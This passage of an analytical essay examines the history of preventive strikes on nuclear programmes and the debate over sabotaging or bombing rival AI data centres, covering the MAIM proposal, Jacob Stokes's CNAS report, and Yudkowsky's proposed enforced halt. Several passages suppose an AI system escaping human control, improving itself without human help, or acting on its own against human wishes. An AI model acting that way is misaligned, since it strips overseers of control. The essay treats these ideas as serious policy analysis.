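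Much of what is known about the argument in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. General Nikolai Ogarkov thought even a limited strike on the nuclear sites was too risky, because a bomb or two wouldn't defeat China and the Soviet Union would be stuck in an endless war against an enormous population. Shevchenko also thought the prospect of a hostile American reaction helped stop the plan. President Nixon had told his advisers in August that letting China be crushed was against American interests.

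It is unclear whether the Soviet leaders ever came close to attacking. They may have spread the threat mainly to get China to negotiate. If so, the threat worked, because the two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September and border talks began in October. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that month.

### Israel, October 1973

Israel in 1973 is the clearest case of a government that correctly expected an attack within hours and still let the enemy strike first. Before dawn on 6 October, a trusted source told Israeli intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. David Elazar, the chief of staff, asked for permission to bomb Syria first. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan opposed him. Prime Minister Golda Meir sided with Dayan but agreed to call up a large part of the reserves.

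Meir's main reason for not striking first was that Israel would need American help and might not get it if it had started the war. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, roughly four hours earlier than the Israelis expected. Israel lost more than 2,600 soldiers in the war. The United States began a large airlift of weapons on 14 October. Meir later wrote that a first strike might have saved lives at the beginning, but that Israel would then not have received the airlift.

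She may have been right. A first strike was also less useful than in 1967, because Egypt and Syria now had dense anti-aircraft defences and better shelters for their aircraft. Israel held Sinai and the Golan Heights, which gave it room to absorb the first blow. Reiter's point about the political damage from firing first fits this case well, though that damage probably matters more to a small state that depends on a powerful ally than it would to the United States or China.

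### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, the US defence secretary, had the Pentagon prepare a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and aircraft. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser under the first President Bush, publicly called for a strike if North Korea refused full inspections. Perry later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it" (quoted in Fuhrmann).

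Perry was confident the raid would succeed, but he didn't recommend it, because he expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. American commanders estimated that a full war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, strongly opposed a strike. The administration chose sanctions and military reinforcements instead, though Perry thought those might lead to war too.

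In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and brought back a North Korean offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October, North Korea shut the reactor and let inspectors monitor it, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

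The agreement eventually failed, but it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. That compares well with the delays from the raids on Iraq and Iran, and inspectors could see that the reactor was off.

### Comparing the reasons

| | Expected retaliation | Doubts about targets | Other governments | Moral objection | Hope of a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union | Invasion of Western Europe | Serious | Allies exposed to attack | Strong | Little |
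| US and China | Attacks on Taiwan or US bases | Serious | Moscow refused to help | Mainly concern for reputation | Little |
| Soviet Union and China | A very long war | Unclear | Washington disapproved | No sign | Border talks |
| Israel, 1973 | War expected anyway | Few | Needed American support | No sign | None |
| US and North Korea | Artillery fire on Seoul | Some plutonium perhaps already hidden | South Korea opposed | Little sign | Strong after Carter's visit |

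These governments mostly feared conventional retaliation, much of which would have fallen on allies. China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 were much weaker than the United States, but each could seriously harm a US ally. A state can therefore deter a preventive strike even if it cannot win the war that follows or reach the attacker's territory.

Other governments mattered in every case. Israel depended on a patron, the United States wanted a partner against China, and South Korea would have suffered most of the damage from a war over Yongbyon. American restraint might have made little difference if an ally had been willing to act alone. In 2007 Israel bombed Syria's reactor itself after President George W. Bush refused its request that the United States do so. Fuhrmann notes that Bush refused because he expected a severe reaction to an attack without warning or a public justification.

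Poor intelligence was a stronger reason for restraint than leaders realised, at least over China. It is hardest to judge how much moral objections influenced decisions, because they appear most clearly in the Soviet case, where an attack also looked least likely to succeed. Bismarck's objection that nobody can see far enough ahead is closest to Robert Johnson's reasoning, since Johnson doubted that the danger was as great as Kennedy feared.

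### Do leaders' beliefs decide the matter?

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks these decisions depend heavily on what leaders believed about nuclear weapons before they took office. Some leaders expect the spread of nuclear weapons to be disastrous, while more optimistic ones expect nuclear-armed states to deter each other. In her 2017 article, reviewed by Volpe (2018) in *Article Review 91*, she argues that a leader does not consider using force only if he is an optimist and also thinks he can deter the particular country that is building the bomb. Optimists who see that country as aggressive and hard to deter will still ask for military plans.

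Whitlark mainly compares Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, because they faced the same Chinese programme a year apart with many of the same advisers. Kennedy had long feared that new nuclear arsenals would lead to accidents and encourage other countries to build their own, and he doubted that anyone could deter Mao. Johnson was less alarmed. According to Georgia Tech, her later book also covers both Bushes, Clinton and several Israeli prime ministers, and argues that leaders' personal beliefs are the main force behind such policies.

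Volpe finds the argument valuable but incomplete. Kennedy had already ordered studies of an attack, so Johnson didn't need to ask for any. Johnson may also have looked at the options and decided it was too late. He later championed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which is odd for an optimist about proliferation. Optimism also seems too rare among American officials to explain why attacks are so rare. The first Bush administration ruled out force against North Korea even though some senior members, including Dick Cheney, were very pessimistic about proliferation.

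The events of September 1964 add to these doubts. Johnson's advisers kept open the options of joint action with Moscow and strikes during a wider war, which doesn't look like a refusal to consider force. Johnson also had information Kennedy lacked, including a thorough study of the drawbacks of attacking and a clear record of Soviet refusals. Whitlark's theory is more convincing about who asks for an attack plan than about who carries one out. Kennedy was deeply pessimistic, yet he didn't attack in the ten months between his instructions to the CIA and his death.

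### When the rival already has nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann and Kreps's data do not cover attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons. No state has openly bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom Fuhrmann quotes, found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine". But Soviet leaders considered one in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, though they missed.

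Nuclear weapons change the calculation even if retaliation is unlikely. In the earlier example, a strike made sense because it cost the attacker 1 and prevented a loss of 3. Suppose the rival has nuclear weapons and a nuclear reply would cost the attacker 200. The strike is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a reply is below 1 per cent. If the attacker expects to lose 21 instead of 3 by waiting, it will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. Nuclear weapons are therefore better at deterring a government whose fear is moderate than one that thinks its survival is at stake.

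The attacker also can't easily escape the risk by destroying the weapons first. If a rival has 20 bombs and a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is only about 12 per cent, and on average two would survive.

Although China had no nuclear weapons when Johnson's advisers met in September 1964, fear for Taiwan and American bases was one of the arguments against an attack. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024, and some of its missiles can reach American cities. The United States has several thousand warheads. A raid by either country on the other's data centres would leave those weapons intact. The victim might well decide that lost computers weren't worth a nuclear war, and respond with conventional missiles or a cyberattack. But the attacker would be relying on the victim to make that judgement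 while under attack and unsure what was coming next.

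## The case for striking, or threatening to strike, a rival's AI data centres

Few people who write about attacking data centres want it to happen. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to threaten sabotage so that nobody races for superintelligence. Jacob Stokes wants the United States to work out in advance when it might intervene against a Chinese project. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the most dangerous research, enforced by force only as a last resort.

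### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They described a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. All three think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging a project is much easier than protecting one.

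Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mainly fear that superintelligence would let one state escape nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* is their reply to critics, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they think the pace of invention matters more than any one weapon, because a state with sole access to superhuman scientists could keep producing new weapons before its rivals could counter the last ones.

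In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They call this an "intelligence recursion" to distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

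Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival when it starts a recursion, and then does ten years' worth of research every year, a rate that OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed. When the rival reaches the same starting point six months later, the leader is ahead by five years of research at the old pace. If the rival can start its own recursion then, it will stay six months behind, but the leader will make five years' worth of progress in each six months. If it can't, it will be nine and a half years behind a year after the leader started. Nobody knows whether research can speed up this much, and the argument depends heavily on it.

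A promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes wouldn't help, because other states couldn't rely on it. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises. This is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem, since a state that could disarm all its rivals would no longer need their goodwill.

They also fear that the state running a recursion would lose control of what it built. Its allies would then be in as much danger as its enemies, because it might be unable to keep even honest promises. The usual theory of preventive war doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that one of the two states ends up with the power.

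### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of responses that starts with espionage, so that a government knows what its rival is building, and then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. A government that starts with the milder steps can show its alarm and give its rival time to stop before doing anything likely to start a war.

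The threat only works if the rival's AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres used for frontier AI are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes training clusters of more than 100,000 chips and single training runs that could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies guard their secrets poorly and depend on fragile supply chains. Protecting all of this would take years and slow a company relative to its competitors.

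That is a good argument about the near term, which is all they claim. But if protection is slow rather than impossible, a government may worry that its chance to attack is running out, as Marco Rubio did about Iran's "line of immunity". MAIM's authors see this danger and propose several ways to make the regime steadier:

- governments explain their ladders to each other and say which national interests an AI project would threaten;
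- they hold regular talks to clarify what would provoke sabotage;
- they avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation;
- they build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people;
- they let others verify what they are doing, for example by confirming where chips are or allowing inspections that AI systems help to carry out.

The third measure would be hard for a government to accept. It has a precedent in the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, leaving their own cities exposed so that neither would doubt the other's ability to retaliate. But those cities were safe unless someone started a war, whereas a government that left its data centres exposed under MAIM would be accepting that a rival might hit them in peacetime.

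### Hendrycks and Khoja's defence

By September 2025 MAIM had many critics. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that much of the criticism applied to the race for superintelligence itself, since states will have poor intelligence about each other's progress and fear sudden breakthroughs whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, and sabotage gives it a less destructive option.

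Fearon's model shows how this could work. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, so peace was worth at most 2.8 to it and war was worth 6. Suppose it could keep its chance at 0.7 for another year through sabotage that reduced its payoff by 0.2. Peace would then be worth as much as 1 − 0.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2, and it would no longer need to fight. The sabotage would have to work every year, though, and the victim would have to tolerate it, because a forceful response would start a war.

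Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem: the threat might not deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose that a project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded, and that sabotage would destroy it but do no further harm. On average, the state gains by trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. If its rivals would also impose a penalty of 4 when they sabotaged the project, the figure falls to about 64 per cent. A threat only to wreck the project therefore has to be almost certain to succeed. Threatening further harm reduces the certainty needed but brings the two sides closer to war.

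Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals would know much more about its intentions before considering drastic action. They also think the threat of sabotage could push governments towards an agreement, because no wary state will accept a halt to research unless it can detect cheating and stop it. This argument seems more plausible than the claim that states will give up the race, but it makes actual sabotage a normal part of the regime.

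Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM rests on preemption and doesn't depend on retaliation. A nuclear power deters by promising to respond after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts when it believes a rival's project is becoming an imminent threat, and the victim doesn't need to know who did it. They compare this with "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". By the definitions used here, the American raid on Iran was preventive, and so is MAIM, because the rival isn't about to attack. The comparison also looks weaker now, because a second, much larger war with Iran began five months after they made it.

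Proponents argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This is very hard to argue under current law. They expect opinion to change as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about opinion, but nuclear deterrence never required governments to tolerate actual attacks on their territory.

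The remaining dispute is about when a state should act. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line. They prefer the start of a recursion, when a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections. If Abecassis is right, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

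They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, while outsiders could not tell that a recursion had begun without knowing what was going on inside a laboratory.

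### What Stokes recommended

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, worked on national security for Joe Biden when Biden was vice-president. In his report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, he examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. He assumes for the analysis that AGI arrives, and does not predict whether it will.

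His view of AGI is much more restrained than Hendrycks's. He doubts that building it would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes fail. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that AI developers in China, unlike those in Silicon Valley, don't treat it as their central aim and may never do so. If he is right on both points, power would probably shift more slowly than Hendrycks fears, and states would have less reason to attack early.

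Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb anything. One is an exercise in which American officials would practise deciding when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants Washington to track progress towards AGI, talk to China about it, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

In the controversial passages, Stokes describes what a state could do if its rival were ahead. One option is sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg paraphrases him as reasoning that states already partly accept cyberattacks as something short of war, so cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option is kinetic attack, which he calls "the most dangerous", with the highest risk of escalation.

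If a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, he would have Washington consider military strikes on the data centres involved, even before China had the finished system. Officials would first have to decide which facilities to hit and with what, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

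That is still only planning, and American researchers were already doing something similar. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants respond to an invented crisis under a simulated national security adviser.

Detailed planning can also lead a government away from an attack. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of a raid on China's nuclear programme set out so many drawbacks that it strengthened the case for restraint, and in 1994 William Perry had a plan to strike Yongbyon but chose not to recommend it. A good planning exercise might well show American officials that they couldn't tell whether China was close to AGI, or couldn't stop it without unacceptable consequences. But a government that has already chosen targets and weapons can attack much faster in a crisis, before anyone has reconsidered.

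### Headlines and reactions

Press coverage soon presented the exercise as a proposal to attack. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that advice to a former Obama official. The article also says Stokes suggests that AGI is inevitable, but he only assumes this for the sake of argument. In the passage TechRadar quotes, he writes about sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which describes what either country might do if it fell behind.

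Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, came closer to Stokes's position, because Stokes does want officials to consider strikes, and the article's short description refers only to preparing drills. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, dropped the distinction again. The Chinese news site Guancha dropped it too, calling the idea utterly reckless and warning that it would push competition over technology straight towards a shooting war.

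An angrier commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat.

The commentary treats Stokes's report as a sign of where American policy may be going. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, so it is reasonable to think that the institute's ideas can reach the government. But CNAS takes no institutional positions and attributes its publications to their authors alone. Stokes was describing how officials of an earlier generation had learned to think about nuclear weapons when he said the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications",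 but the commentary presents this as an admission that he set out to change policy.

The misreadings matter because Chinese officials who believe that Washington is preparing to bomb data centres have a reason to protect them, hide them or plan attacks of their own, any of which would make the United States more suspicious. Schelling's advice to reduce a rival's fear of surprise attack is hard to follow when the planning takes place in public. Stokes also recommends talking to Beijing about AGI, but that part of his report drew much less attention.

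The best American criticism came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington. He said it would be the "height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might or might not use them, and that doing so could start a war between two nuclear powers. His point about future use is Bismarck's objection to forecasts, which is stronger here because a data centre has so many ordinary uses. Stokes himself accepts that a strike could start such a war.

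TechRadar asks whether China could claim the same right to bomb American data centres, and how anyone would verify that a country had AGI. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Futurism, the technology magazine that published Wilkins's article, objected that AGI "remains a fantasy". This objection is weaker, because governments regularly plan for dangers that may never arrive.

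### Force behind a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expects superintelligence to kill everyone, whichever country builds it, unless researchers first learn how to control it. In an essay for Time magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training.

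Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the member countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He has since said that he was calling for conventional force by states acting under an agreement, not a nuclear first strike.

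Later proposals turned this into a procedure. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and published a draft treaty to go with it. The treaty would put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under international monitoring. States that found good evidence of forbidden work would first try measures such as sanctions and appeals to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could use cyber sabotage, seize the hardware, or destroy it by military force. Members would agree in advance not to treat proportionate action of this kind as a provocation.

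Fearon's model has no central authority to enforce agreements. The draft treaty is meant to fill that gap by having its members enforce the rules themselves. A country that joined would know what it was giving up and what would happen if it cheated. It would also have less to fear from its rivals, since they would have accepted the same limits. This is an advantage over MAIM, which leaves each government to decide alone when another has gone too far.

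The treaty would be much easier to enforce against a small country than against the United States or China. If either of those two left, the other members would face the same nuclear risk that has so far kept states from openly bombing a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme in peacetime. The members also couldn't lawfully bomb a country that had never joined without the Security Council's authorisation, because a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't accepted it. The low limit on cluster size would also make violations hard to confirm. Sixteen such chips fit into two servers, so the members would often have to act on intelligence reports of the kind that proved wrong about Iraq.

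Whether a strike is worth the risk of war depends mostly on how likely the data centre is to cause a disaster. Suppose that bombing it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, which is 100 million deaths on average. If leaving it alone had a 10 per cent chance of leading to the death of all eight billion people, that would be 800 million deaths on average, and the strike would be the less deadly choice. Once the chance of disaster falls below 1.25 per cent, the strike becomes the deadlier choice. Yudkowsky puts the chance far above that, so his conclusion follows from his premise, but many researchers who take the danger seriously would put the risk from any single data centre far lower. The calculation also assumes that the strike removes the danger for good, when it might only postpone it.

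### Who is rising, and would anyone really attack?

| | MAIM | Stokes | Enforced halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is rising | Any state close to superintelligence | China, after a surprise breakthrough | AI systems themselves, whoever builds them |
| What they fear | A sudden end to nuclear deterrence, or loss of control | Chinese gains in wealth, arms and influence | Human extinction |
| Why a promise isn't enough | The leader could break it safely, or fail to control its AI | Outsiders might not see AGI coming | No builder can guarantee control |
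| Purpose of the threat or plan | To deter, with sabotage if that fails | To prepare a decision | To deter, with a strike on any state that goes ahead |

Stokes's motive is the closest to that of an ordinary preventive strike, because he fears that a particular rival will grow stronger. For Yudkowsky, the builder's nationality doesn't matter, so an American project would be as legitimate a target as a Chinese one.

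MAIM applies to the United States as well as China, which makes it an odd strategy for Americans to recommend. The United States leads by some months in the most advanced models, so the first recursion may well happen in an American data centre. An American government that adopted MAIM would then have to hold its own companies back, or accept that China had good reason to sabotage them.

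## The case against strikes on AI data centres

A government would have reason to sabotage a rival's AI, or to hold back its own companies for fear of sabotage, only if a lead in AI could leave other countries defenceless. James Fearon, whose 1995 model underlies much of the case for preventive war, doubts that it could in his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so the fear that a rival will get AGI first doesn't justify attacking. This is consistent with his model, since he doesn't expect AGI to shift power much between nuclear-armed states.

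### Would AGI end nuclear deterrence?

Even if AGI made one country enormously rich, it still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a country with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities first. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and nuclear crises to auctions, which a weaker country can win if it is willing to run a greater risk.

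To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a surprise attack that destroyed practically all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts the attack would work, mainly because it would be so complex. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended while the target used decoys.

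Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand either. Suppose it had 1,000 steps, all of which had to work. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the attack would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The attacker would need to know which reliability figure was right, but couldn't learn this from a simulation, because the result would depend on the programmers' assumptions. A real attack could succeed despite some failures, but if it missed one submarine, the attacker might lose several cities.

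Hacking the rival's command systems would probably disable its weapons only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government before the systems recovered. A state that feared such an attack could also isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks.

A missile shield would have a different weakness, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state that feared a perfect shield could also smuggle weapons into its rival's territory. The country with AGI would have to block all such routes, and its rivals would look for new ones as soon as they saw the shield going up.

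Hendrycks and Khoja mainly fear the pace at which the leader could invent new weapons, so a list of countermeasures to known threats doesn't fully answer them. Fearon replies that after an invention, someone still has to build the factories, fix the faults and train an army to use the result, and thousands of people have to agree on how to do it. He is probably right that this work would slow the leader down. But it would also slow the rival's countermeasures, and he accepts that such delays could matter in a conventional war. China might, for example, use AI to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

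Fearon also objects to arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. He argues that if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, no policy would offer protection, and the only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a good objection to crippling a rival's project while continuing one's own. It has less force against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who comes close to accepting that all such research should be destroyed.

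In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. This is a fair reason not to be certain, but it does very little to help a government decide whether to attack, because a threat that nobody can describe provides no clue about when to strike or whether a strike would work.

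Their title refers to three risks of a race: that a rival wins, that the race starts a war, or that people lose control of the AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts against human wishes, and nuclear weapons offer no obvious protection from it. His argument therefore does not answer that part of the case for MAIM. But a government that bombed its rival's data centres out of fear of losing control would have to close its own frontier projects too, or it would only have changed which country risked losing control.

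### What leaders believe

A war could happen even if Fearon is right, because governments act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to make itself invulnerable to nuclear attack, they might strike to prevent it, even if such a defence was impossible to build. German leaders in 1914 and American leaders in 2003 acted on mistaken beliefs about a rival's growing strength.

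A rival's beliefs about AGI can also lead it not to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to learn from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to gamble on a disarming nuclear strike, for the same reasons that make such a strike hard to carry out. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other might try one. But an attack on data centres requires much less confidence than an attack on a nuclear arsenal. A frightened government could attack data centres without believing it could win a nuclear war, as long as it believed its rival would choose not to start one over their loss.

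### What can a rival see?

Even a government that was right about the danger would need to know when to act, and Arnold (2025) gives several reasons why it might not in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Governments can track a rival's chips and data centres, but these don't reliably show its progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can produce large gains on modest hardware. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

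A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice and respond. They would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen laboratories are developing advanced models in the United States alone. A spy who can see how far a rival has got may also be able to steal its work, so the rival has reason to treat every spy as a thief and to spread false information that makes its own research look less advanced.

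Arnold describes two mistakes American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new design that put China far ahead. False alarms could well be more common for AI than for the suspected weapons programmes in the earlier example. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who also contributed to the collection, thinks outward signs alone are unlikely to show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes.

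It is also unclear what officials should look for. Wildeford and Delaney compare AI progress to slicing a salami. Each step is small, and a government that tolerated the last one will find it hard to justify a war over the next. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research. But Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI may already have begun, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. If people's share of the work shrinks gradually, outsiders may never be able to tell when research became fully automated.

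In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM replied that outsiders could notice thousands of AI systems doing research by themselves, and that governments could adjust their red lines through official and unofficial talks. Hendrycks and Khoja also count on inspections to improve visibility.

Those are reasonable replies, but they depend on an inspection system that doesn't exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if communication fails, early acts of sabotage would still show the rival that it had crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. A victim that thinks its equipment broke down by accident has received no warning, and one that knows who was responsible may retaliate.

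Arnold also fears a spiral in which each country expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is near, and so decides to attack first. That would be preemption in the strict sense. But the pressure to attack first seems weaker than he suggests, at least for missile strikes. Bombing a rival's data centres does not stop the rival's missiles from hitting one's own, so attacking first brings little protection. It would bring more if the rival's main weapon were an AI system running in those data centres, because the attack would then remove the means of retaliation. A government that believed this would think it had the kind of first-strike advantage Israel had in 1967.

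Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage disagrees, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, MAIM has a drawback, because threats that slow AI research also prolong those uncertain years.

### Deterrence before anything has happened

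Despite its name, MAIM works very differently from mutual assured destruction. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a study from the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, deterrence requires a clear red line and a credible commitment to impose a cost on anyone who crosses it. The study finds that MAIM doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence in its present form. Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar result by listing seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. Most of the contrast comes down to these points:

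| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | Progress in AI, with no agreed limit |
| Can the other side see it? | Usually | Perhaps not, and it may misjudge the danger |
| Can it identify who is responsible? | Usually | AI could make an attacker hard to trace |
| Would the response work? | Very probably | Unknown, since the rival may rebuild or move the work |
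| Could the technology act by itself? | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Do both sides understand the rules? | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair. They point out that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its own assumptions have often come under strain, and that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They are right that a threat to sabotage research needn't work like a threat to retaliate. But the difference matters a great deal for peace, because a government that is unsure what its rival is doing can usually wait under nuclear deterrence, while under MAIM it has to decide whether to attack a country that has attacked nobody, since by the time it is sure, it may be too late.

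In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He regards this as MAIM's worst feature. With his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, he has also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoia.

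Mazarr also doubts the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders could answer that a state wouldn't need to hit them all, because the most advanced training takes place in a few very large data centres. That may be true for now, but Mazarr expects computing to spread across more varied networks of chips.

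Even a strike on a few sites could lead to nuclear war, so the targeted state may be able to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination, which might never happen, than risk nuclear war by attacking. They also point out that training AI models is normal and legal, while firing missiles at a data centre is not, and governments tend to stick with what is normal.

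MAIM's escalation ladder is a partial answer, because it starts with espionage and covert sabotage, which carry less risk. Hendrycks and Khoja add that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to prepare for this work, since it is already their job. They are probably right about these early steps, so some sabotage is quite likely, but their argument is much weaker evidence about whether a government would use missiles if the sabotage failed.

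### When would a government attack?

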